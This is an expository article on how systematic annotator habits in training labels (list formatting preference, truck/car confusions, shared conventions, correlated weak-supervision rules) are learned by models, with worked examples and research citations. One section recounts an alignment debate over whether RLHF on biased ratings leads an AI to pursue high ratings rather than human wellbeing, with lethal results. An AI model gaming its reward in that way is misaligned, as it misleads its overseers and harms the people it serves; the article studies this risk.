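# How consistent annotator habits in training labels become model behaviour

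## Labels, annotators and the kinds of labelling error

Machine-learning models learn much of their behaviour from labels, which are judgements about examples, such as that a photograph shows a truck or that one answer is better than another. Labels come from annotators, which may be crowd workers, experts, hand-written rules or other models. Annotators make scattered mistakes, but they also have habits. An annotator habit is a tendency to label, write or choose in the same way whenever certain features are present, whether or not the task calls for it.

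Human annotators often prefer answers formatted as lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this bias towards structure with a question about the benefits of exercise, which a chatbot can answer by naming three benefits in a sentence or by putting the same three in a numbered list. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Many of those choices were probably sound, because some material reads better as a list. But each comparison records only which answer won, not why. A model could learn from it to organise its answers well, but it could also learn that numbered lists earn approval everywhere, even in a letter of condolence. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small amount of data can create this bias. Adding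 comparisons that favoured lists, amounting to less than 1% of the training data, was enough to tilt a model of human preferences towards them.

### Learning from labels

In supervised training, a developer collects items x, each with a label y. The model makes a prediction for x, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from y, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. With the usual classification loss, the model scores best by predicting the frequencies of the labels. If annotators label 20% of trucks of some recognisable type as "car", the best-scoring model gives "car" a probability of 20% for that type.

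The training target in this calculation is whatever annotators would write. The developer hopes that it matches the correct answer, written y* in the literature, but y* does not appear in the calculation.

### Training from human feedback

Some tasks have no single correct answer that an annotator could write down as the label. No one can specify the correct reply to a person who is panicking about a presentation, for example, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences to train a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with supervised training, which turns a text-completing model into one that follows instructions. Three further steps then incorporate human preferences.

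Raters are annotators who compare or score a model's answers. In a comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns an answer into a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

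P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, e^r, where r is its score, and that it wins with a probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two answers' strengths. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is strongest when the current scores give the rater's choice a low probability.

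The formula also puts a price on a habit. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a lead of 0.64. If raters chose lists at that rate between answers of otherwise equal quality, the reward model would fit their choices best by awarding 0.64 points for the list itself. (The answers in the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied differed in other ways too, so the real premium on format could be smaller or larger.)

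In the third step, developers train the policy, the model that produces the answers. It answers a stock of prompts, the reward model scores the results, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the objective as maximising

average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_base the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, so the second term penalises drift from π_base. A larger β weakens this penalty and raises the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. Raters take no part at this stage, so their tastes reach the policy only through r.

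RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models also supply many of the comparisons, although according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What a wrong label depends on

Suppose annotators sort roadside photographs into cars, trucks and buses, and vehicle records give the true class y* of each photograph. All figures in this example are invented.

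Random label noise consists of errors that do not depend on the content of the item. For example, if an annotator's finger slips while sorting photographs into three classes, the error is equally likely on any photograph and equally likely to produce either wrong label. With an error rate δ and K classes, the correct label has probability 1 − δ and each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1). For an error rate of 10% and three classes, each wrong label has probability 5%.

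More often, annotators confuse some classes more than others. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators mistaking trucks for automobiles in low-resolution images. A transition matrix T records these tendencies. The entry in row i and column j is p(label = j | y* = i), the probability that an item of true class i gets label j, and each row sums to 1.

| True class | Label "car" | Label "truck" | Label "bus" |
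|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Bus | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Annotators label a fifth of the trucks "car" but hardly ever label a car "truck". The matrix gives every truck the same chance of being mislabelled, although some photographs make the mistake more likely. If a third of the trucks are shown head-on, which hides the cargo bed, annotators might label 56% of those "car" but only 2% of the trucks in side view. The average is still 20%, so the matrix is unchanged, but the errors now follow a visible feature that a model can learn. Describing these errors requires a probability that depends on the item as well as the class, p(label | x, y*).

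In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) deliberately produce item-dependent errors by degrading images before a pool of classifiers labels them. For example, lowering the contrast of a dog image hides the fur and snout until the outline could be a black cat's.

Suppose two annotators split the head-on trucks equally. One labels 12% of them "car". The other, who works on a small phone screen, labels every one "car". Together they produce the 56%, but almost all of it comes from one person who always responds to that view in the same way. The full description is p(label | x, y*, r), where r is the rater, not the reward score.

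Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, regard this last form as ideal for simulating human error, since blurred images draw more mistakes and expert raters make fewer. Their simulated labels, which depend on the item, were slightly closer to real human labels than those produced by random or class-based flipping. Simpler descriptions remain in use partly because the full one requires so much data. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) shows that item-dependent noise is the special case in which a single labelling process covers the whole dataset. Many methods make that assumption, but they need a great many labels from that one annotator, as *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) points out. Its remedy is to borrow information from annotators with similar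 error patterns.

Errors that depend on the class, the item or the annotator are collectively called structured label noise. The field's other terms can be misleading. In the scheme that *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows, slips of the finger are noise "completely at random", errors that depend only on the true class are noise "at random", and errors that also depend on the item's features are noise "not at random". Mislabelling a fifth of all trucks as cars would therefore count as random, which is not what most people would take the word to mean.

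A single label per item cannot show whether an error was a slip or a habit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and splits its error into parts from the item, the annotator and the moment. In its fact-checking example, an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false in both of two trials. The same annotator gets a claim about Venus right once and wrong once, as a tired or distracted person might. The paper also reports all three sources of variation in real data from a language task, with items contributing the most. That dataset had four annotators, which is very few for estimating how much annotators differ.

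### Errors and conventions

Every formula for label noise above contains the true label y*, but an item may not have one if the instructions don't cover it. Suppose one of the photographs shows a pickup. If the instructions state that anything with an open cargo bed is a truck, then "car" is an error. If they don't mention pickups, there is no correct answer yet, and the annotators have to settle on one themselves, whether by discussing it on a forum, copying the worked examples, or having the same intuition. If they settle on "car", none of them has made a mistake. They have formed a labelling convention, which is a habit that most annotators of a dataset share, so that it looks like the rule of the task. The model will learn the convention along with everything else, and this does no harm until someone uses the model where a different rule applies, such as a toll operator that charges pickups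 as trucks.

Sometimes annotators never agree on a label. Chew and colleagues allow for this by giving each annotator their own truth, which combines a shared interpretation of the item with that person's stable reading of it. Two people with different thresholds for "offensive" can then disagree without either being wrong by their own standard.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such differences from errors. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. In one item, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6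 cents" each, and the second put it at up to $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the text sets no upper limit. One chose implication and another chose contradiction, but neither stood by their explanation in the second round. Both labels therefore counted as errors, although two other annotators found the contradiction reasonable.

This procedure catches slips and misreadings well, but it would miss a convention, because annotators who share one will presumably give the same label a month later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with raters who interpret "helpful" differently. One takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. Each may apply their own reading with perfect consistency, in which case a consistency check finds no error.

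Label cleaning assumes that a correct label exists and can replace the wrong one. That is true when an annotator's finger slips, but not for the pickups. A tool that looks for labels out of line with the rest will flag the one annotator who wrote "truck", and changing that label to match the others makes the dataset more uniform and the convention harder to see. Fixing the pickup labels requires deciding what pickups should be called, writing that decision into the instructions, and then labelling them again.

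Ghafouri and colleagues similarly match remedies to causes. They would exclude or downweight answers from raters who had no preference to report, rewrite the question where raters read it differently, and keep disagreement that reflects real differences in values. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues describe standard practice as treating all conflicting choices as noisy observations of one truth. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The filter was therefore far from neutral, though we can't tell from this result which verdicts were better.

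### Where habits come from

Instructions are the obvious source of labelling error. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites a classic finding from survey research that people answer differently when asked about forbidding cigarette advertisements on television than when asked about allowing them. The order of the questions also affects answers, both in opinion polls and in hate speech labelling. What the instructions omit can matter just as much. Lambert remarks that raters' preference for answers that agree with them often falls outside the criteria anyone would think to include.

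Labelling errors can also arise when annotators try to save effort. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) lists satisficing, choosing an answer merely to get through the task, among the known weaknesses of surveys. A rater comparing two long answers can avoid much of the reading by picking the one that looks more thorough.

Annotators with a shared background develop habits that none of them would notice individually. People without medical training are likely to misjudge the same medical claims, so asking another person from the same pool will not help much. Vague category boundaries, as with pickups and "helpful", also produce shared habits, because annotators settle unclear cases using whatever assumptions they have in common.

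Some habits come from the wish to please. Survey respondents agree with statements regardless of what they think, and on sensitive questions they give the answer they expect others to approve of. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people with no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

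## Why random errors average out and consistent errors are learned

A model learns to give the most common label for each kind of item. Scattered errors rarely change which label that is, but a consistent annotator habit can.

### What the best-scoring model predicts

Take all the items that look alike to the model, such as photographs of trucks from the front, and call their shared appearance x. Annotators give label j to a fraction p_j of them, and the model gives label j a probability q_j. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, charges the model −log q_j each time the label turns out to be j. Its average loss on these items is therefore

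−Σ p_j log q_j = −Σ p_j log p_j + Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j)

The first term on the right doesn't contain q, so the model's predictions can't change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is lowest when q_j = p_j for every label, so the best-scoring model reproduces the annotators' frequencies, p(label | x). If it then answers with its most probable label, it will be wrong exactly where the annotators' most frequent label is wrong.

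In the invented truck example, if the 20% of wrong labels fell evenly on all trucks, "truck" would still be the most common label for every view, and the model would answer correctly every time. But annotators labelled 56% of the head-on trucks "car", so the best-scoring model calls all of them cars and gets a third of all trucks wrong. It is less accurate than the annotators on head-on views, but more accurate on side views, where it doesn't repeat their occasional mistakes.

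This result assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the label frequencies, has enough data to estimate them, and gives its most probable answer. A chatbot usually samples from its probabilities instead, so it would repeat an error found in 20% of the labels about a fifth of the time.

### What more annotators can fix

Suppose annotators sort product reviews into positive and negative, and each of them gets 30% of ordinary reviews wrong, independently of the others. A majority vote of five is wrong when at least three of them err, which has probability

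10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

Now suppose that 5% of the reviews in the dataset are sarcastic complaints, such as "Wonderful, it broke on the first day", and that every annotator mistakes them for praise.

| Annotators per review | Wrong labels, ordinary reviews | Wrong labels, sarcastic reviews | Wrong labels, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 100% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 100% | 25.5% |
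| 5 | 16.3% | 100% | 20.5% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 100% | 12.4% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 100% | 7.5% |

Sarcasm accounts for five percentage points of error in every row, which is about a seventh of the wrong labels with one annotator and two thirds with 21.

The sarcastic reviews also look like the most reliable part of the dataset. All five annotators agree on every one of them, but on only 17% of the ordinary reviews. A developer who kept only the unanimous labels, hoping for more accurate labels, would raise the share of sarcastic reviews from 5% to nearly a quarter, and all of them would be mislabelled. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out that people who rate AI models can be consistent and still inaccurate if their judgements don't reflect the quality that the developer wants to measure.

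Majority voting reduces errors that fewer than half of annotators make on an item and amplifies errors that more than half make. For example, if each annotator independently misreads 60% of sarcastic reviews, a majority of five misreads 68% of them, and the figure approaches 100% as more annotators join. More sophisticated methods of combining labels, such as Dawid-Skene, estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others, so sharing a habit with them raises an annotator's estimated reliability.

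Most datasets have only one or a few labels per item, but training does something similar to voting across items that resemble each other. A network might see thousands of complaints that mention a refund. If annotators randomly label 30% of them "positive", the network still learns from the other 70% that such complaints are negative, and it can end up more accurate than its training labels.

### How much noise a network tolerates

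Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case of random labelling in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 for each correctly labelled image. At that ratio, about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still recognised 91% of test digits after training on this data.

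Networks tolerated less label noise on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, accuracy was 70% with five random labels per correct one, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the model's five best guesses. The networks could still learn because random labels push the parameters in directions that roughly cancel, while correct labels keep pushing them the same way. The networks are old now, but this explanation doesn't depend on their age.

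Random noise weakens the signal, but a larger dataset can restore it. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. If annotators consistently label sarcastic reviews as positive, having them label more of these reviews would only increase the probability the model assigns to the positive label.

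Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which some wrong labels were more common than others. They fixed α at 20, which with uniform noise makes about 14% of the labels for each digit correct and gives each of the nine wrong labels about 9.5%. A parameter δ set the skew. The noise was uniform at δ = 0, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label was as common as the right one. They ranked the wrong labels by frequency in three ways: from most to least easily confused with the right digit, from least to most easily confused, and in random order.

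For all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise and fell only when δ approached 1. Random order reduced accuracy slightly more than confusable digits did. The cross-entropy argument predicts this, because the right label remains the most common until it ties with the wrong label at δ = 1. The experiment stopped at the tie, so the wrong label was never more common than the right one.

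Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out where such ties occur. Suppose each item's true class is clear, there are c classes, and a fraction ε of labels is wrong. Under uniform noise the right label ties with each wrong one when

ε = (c − 1)/c

The tipping point is 90% noise with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand. If the errors in each class are instead split equally among only s wrong labels, the tipping point falls to s/(s + 1). In the worst case, all the errors in a class go to a single wrong label, as when annotators mistake trucks only for cars. The tipping point is then 50%, however many classes there are.

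When errors depend on the item, no single percentage of wrong labels marks the limit of what a model can tolerate, because the outcome depends on the balance of right and wrong labels within each kind of item. Oyen and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data made up of points on a plane. The most harmful noise affected the clearest examples, those farthest from the border with another class, and gave them the label of the most plausible wrong class. It lowered accuracy significantly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

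That is a deliberately bad case, since annotators make more slips on ambiguous items than on clear ones. But a labelling convention can resemble it. Annotators who call every pickup a car mislabel a whole group of easily recognised vehicles, which may be a small part of the dataset.

### Human errors compared with simulated ones

The noise that Rolnick and colleagues added could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on how that digit was drawn. To study the errors people make, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* collected new labels for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 from three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, includes both the official labels and the new ones, so anyone can count the workers' mistakes.

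The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%. A majority vote, with a random pick when all three disagreed, reduced the error rate to 9.03%. If each worker had erred independently on a random 17.7% of images and chosen among the nine wrong classes at random, the vote would have been wrong on about 6%. Under the same assumptions, the rate would be only 8.3% even if every image with two or more wrong labels counted as a failure. The actual rate is higher because the workers' errors were concentrated in the same classes and images.

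The published figures also show how often all three workers made the same mistake. They agreed on 60.27% of images, and at least one of them was wrong on 40.21%. These add up to 100.48%, so the workers must have agreed on a wrong label for about 0.48% of images, or roughly 240. Independent, uniform errors would have produced about three such images. A vote cannot correct these shared errors, although on some of the 240 images the workers may have been right and the official label wrong.

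The workers also favoured some classes over others, choosing "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer". They confused trucks and automobiles in about 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than most other pairs.

CIFAR-100N, the companion dataset, has 100 classes and one worker per image, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly across the other classes, the correct label would remain the most common one for each class until the error rate reached 99%. But the most common label for images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong one. Workers used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has exactly 500 images. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would mislabel many streetcars, and adding more labels with the same pattern of errors would not correct this.

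*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* then ran popular noise-resistant training methods on the human labels and on synthetic labels whose errors depended only on the class. The results differed consistently, and the human noise was harder to handle. A method's score on synthetic noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle human errors, even when the synthetic labels mix up the same classes that people do.

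### Which errors a network learns first

A large network can eventually memorise its training labels, including random ones, but it tends to learn simple, recurring patterns first and isolated exceptions later.

Suppose a dataset contains 900 photographs of trucks, and the model's score for "truck" on photograph i is w + v_i. All 900 photographs share the weight w, while the weight v_i affects only photograph i and represents the network's capacity to memorise. If the loss is the squared error, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to the sum of the errors on the photographs it affects. At each step, that sum includes all 900 errors for w but only one for each v_i. As a result, the average error of the whole group shrinks 901 times as fast as any difference in error between one photograph and the rest.

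If one photograph of a truck is labelled "car", the model still calls it a truck early in training, as it does with similar photographs. It reproduces the wrong label only much later, when that photograph has gained enough influence on the model.

Now suppose 300 of the trucks face the camera and annotators label every one of those "car". Suppose also that the model has one more weight, which all the head-on photographs share. The same calculation shows that the model learns this exception at least 170 times as fast as it memorises an isolated error. Real networks don't separate shared and private weights so neatly, but examples with common features still reinforce each other's effect on the parameters.

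Developers exploit this order through early stopping, which ends training before the model has memorised the exceptions. This protects well against isolated errors but offers little protection against a common habit, which the model will already have learned along with the rest of the task. Developers usually decide when to stop by measuring accuracy on a separate validation set. If the same annotators labelled that set, learning their habit raises the validation score, so the procedure favours models that have learned it.

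How fast the model learns the habit depends on how often it recurs. If only three of the 900 trucks faced the camera, the model would learn to label them as cars only about four times as fast as it would memorise a single labelling mistake, and early stopping might well prevent it from doing so. Early stopping might also prevent the model from learning a correct label for something equally rare.

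Several repair methods rely on the same order of learning. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side, and each chooses the examples with the smallest loss for the other to learn from, on the assumption that a large loss indicates a wrong label. DivideMix also sorts examples by loss, then treats the suspicious ones as unlabelled. Once a network has learned a habit, however, the wrong labels that follow it have a small loss and pass as clean, and the correct labels that break it look suspicious.

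Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching and DivideMix on their 90 degraded versions of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST and Adult (a table of personal records). The methods failed on some versions in ways that did not occur with similar amounts of noise from simulated fallible raters. The structure of the errors therefore mattered as well as their number. The labels came from classifiers, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how often human habits cause the same failures.

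Good test accuracy does not rule out a learned habit. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* describes a moderately accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second model trained on these labels will learn the same association. It can still do better than chance on correctly labelled images, because a green background is some evidence of a frog.

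### The dispute over regular rater errors

These results became part of an argument about the safety of advanced AI. *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns faithfully from their feedback must learn those errors too, because the best prediction of what raters will choose includes their mistakes. Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them.

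*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Zack Davis, 2024) is a fictional dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia points out that networks can learn MNIST from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong label. She asks why biased ratings would cause death rather than a small loss of performance. The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers.

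Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, took the findings of Rolnick and colleagues as evidence against Yudkowsky. Turner argued that giving a digit the same wrong label much of the time, though not most of it, is surely an error that can be described compactly. If such errors were so damaging, accuracy should have fallen noticeably as they became more frequent, and it didn't.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took Doomimir's side and replied that the correct label had stayed the most probable throughout. If a fifth of the 1s are labelled "7", a model should give "7" a probability of about 20% and still answer "1". Its accuracy should hardly change until the two labels tie, drop to about 50% at that point, and approach zero once "7" is more common. Wentworth read the published curve as falling from nearly 90% to about 50% at the tie.

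Turner objected that accuracy also declined under uniform noise, even though the correct label was always the most common one and the network's top answer should never have changed. The experiments on dataset size explain the decline. A network with limited data cannot estimate label frequencies precisely, so it sometimes picks the wrong label when the correct one is only slightly more common. More data restores its accuracy.

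Wentworth's reading of the experiment is better, because the experiment included no errors that most raters make and so cannot show that networks resist them. Turner is still right that a regular error can do a classifier little harm, as long as it remains in the minority for every kind of item. Yudkowsky's phrase doesn't distinguish such errors from those that most raters make.

Reward models lack even this protection, because policy training uses their scores and not just their top choice. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time when neither is a list, but only 60% of the time when the worse one is. A classifier would still pick the better answer in both cases, but under the Bradley-Terry formula that answer's lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.41. The reward model has learned to add about one point for a list, so a policy can raise its score by adding lists to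 good and bad answers alike.

The fact that models learn consistent errors does not settle whether those errors would be lethal. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asked Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that slight errors would be tolerable if the model were approximately right everywhere, but thought that human ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. One of the milder examples was a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of what a person remembers.

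Tyre suggested that an enormous number of varied examples might specify what people value on every dimension that matters. Wentworth expected an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels, but thought that training on ratings would more likely make it pursue high ratings than happiness. They disagree about what a capable system would do after optimisation had taken it into situations that no rater had judged. Experiments on label noise cannot settle this, because they test a network on images much like those it trained on.

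## Rules and models used as labellers

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often take labels from hand-written rules or other models instead. Training on these cheap, imperfect labels is called weak supervision. Rules and models treat similar items alike, so most of their errors follow a pattern, whereas human labellers also make mistakes because they are tired or press the wrong key.

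### Data programming

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that trains a classifier without a hand-labelled training set, an approach called data programming. Users write labelling functions, which are short programs that vote for an item's label or abstain. In one medical task, the classifier decides whether a sentence says that a chemical causes a disease. One labelling function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If it does, the function votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Other functions might look the pair up in a database or reuse the output of an old classifier.

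Running every function on every item produces a table of votes with many gaps and contradictions. A second component, the label model, estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, because there are no correct answers to check against.

A small example shows how this is possible. Take three functions that never abstain on a yes-or-no question, err independently, and are equally accurate whichever answer is right. Let p_i be the accuracy of function i, and let a_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 0 for coin flipping and 1 for perfection. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

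(1 + a_i · a_j) / 2

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then a_1a_2, a_1a_3 and a_2a_3 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a_1² = 0.48 · 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a_1 is 0.8 and function 1 is 90% accurate. Functions 2 and 3 are 80% and 70% accurate. Reversing the sign of every a fits the votes equally well, so the method has to assume that the functions usually do better than guessing. Snorkel handles abstentions and larger numbers of functions by searching for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

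The label model then weights the votes by these accuracies and gives each item a probability for each label. Finally, an end model, usually a neural network, trains on the items, using these probabilities as labels. An item with an 80% chance of being "true" counts 80% as a "true" example and 20% as a "false" one.

The end model can learn to use clues that none of the labelling functions cover. In the medical task, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about myasthenia gravis "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the end model correctly identified magnesium as the cause. On four public datasets, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

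### Rules that share an error

The weak point is the assumption that the functions err independently. For example, three rules each sort reviews with 80% accuracy, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. Two of the rules look for the same keyword, so they always agree. On one review, those two vote "positive" and the third votes "negative".

A vote that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the label model treats all three rules as independent, the odds of "positive" are 4 · 4 / 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. But the second keyword rule only repeats the first, so the two should count as one vote. That vote and the third rule's cancel out, which leaves a probability of 50%. The end model therefore trains on a label with a probability of 80% when the evidence supports only 50%.

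The damage can be worse when the label model also has to estimate the functions' accuracies. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten functions, five of them identical and right half the time, and five independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the good ones 50%. Whichever group it treats as correct, the other group appears to be right about half the time. The identical functions never disagree with each other and the good ones occasionally do, so treating the identical functions as correct fits the votes slightly better.

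Snorkel's remedy is to search the votes for statistically dependent pairs of functions and include those dependencies in the label model. This works in the most common case, where users write several variants of one rule, but it can't correct an error that every function makes. If all the rules label a sarcastic complaint as praise, their votes on it are identical to their votes on real praise.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express the problem in one line of algebra. Let f be the truth and e_j the error of labeller j, so that its output is g_j = f + e_j. For any h at all,

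g_j = (f + h) + (e_j − h)

The same outputs can result from different combinations of true labels and errors shared by all the labellers. Disagreements between labellers show how their errors differ, but not the errors they share. More unlabelled data doesn't help, so finding the shared errors requires some labels from a more reliable source.

### When a student corrects its labeller

Models trained on weak labels are often more accurate than the labels themselves. Researchers call the labeller the teacher and the model trained on its labels the student. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) studied this effect with a deliberately crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often, and it abstains otherwise.

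In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer errors than the teacher on the items the teacher labelled. Coverage expansion is a separate effect, in which the student also does well on items where the teacher abstained.

A student model that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which would reproduce the rule perfectly but make the model useless on reviews containing neither word. Lang and colleagues instead gave their student sentence embeddings, lists of numbers from a pretrained language model that place texts with similar meanings close together. The student could not reproduce the rule exactly from these embeddings.

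A student model's ability to correct its teacher depends on neighbouring examples. A fan might write that a film has a horrible villain and is a joy from start to finish. The teacher's rule labels this review negative, but it correctly labels a paraphrase that calls the villain incredible as positive. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't copy the mistake on the first version without contradicting the correct label on the second. Copying a mistake therefore contradicts more labels when the wrongly labelled item has many correctly labelled neighbours.

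To make this precise, consider the items of one true class that the teacher has labelled, and let α be the fraction with a wrong label, which must be less than half. A number c measures how closely the two kinds of item are connected. Take any sufficiently large share of the correctly labelled items that a student might get right. The neighbours of those items must include more than c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 0.8 and the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled items right, it must also get at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones right, provided it always gives neighbours the same answer. For such a student, if it also fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, the theorem states that

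student's error ≤ student's disagreement with teacher + α · (1 − 1.5c)

When c = 0, the bound adds very little, because any student's error is at most its disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error. The bound falls as c grows and can drop below α. A more general version also covers students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike.

The experiment produced one success and one failure. Among negative reviews containing either word, the rule was wrong on 11%, the estimated c was 0.85, and the student's error was 4%. Among positive reviews the rule was wrong on 33%, c was only 0.50, and the student's error was 35%, so it corrected nothing overall. On reviews where the rule abstained, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. (The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.)

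A student model is unlikely to correct a teacher's labelling habit that affects a whole group of similar examples. Most paraphrases of a sarcastic complaint are also sarcastic, so a teacher that misreads sarcasm mislabels them all, and the student can adopt the error without contradicting a correct label on any similar example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes correction to "overlap" examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can. If the teacher's habit leaves no overlap examples with correct labels, the student cannot learn the harder pattern from them.

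Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured the gain for models that predict numbers, with error defined as the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels after training. Training picks the function closest to the labels from all those the student can represent. If those functions include the truth and every blend of any two of them, a version of Pythagoras's theorem shows that the student is closer to the truth than the labels are, by at least the misfit. The guaranteed improvement comes entirely from errors the student could not fit, so a student that can reproduce the teacher's errors exactly has zero misfit and no guaranteed improvement.

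### Weak models supervising strong ones

In 2023, when GPT-4 was its strongest public model, OpenAI used the same arrangement to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let small language models stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They reported the performance gap recovered:

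(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

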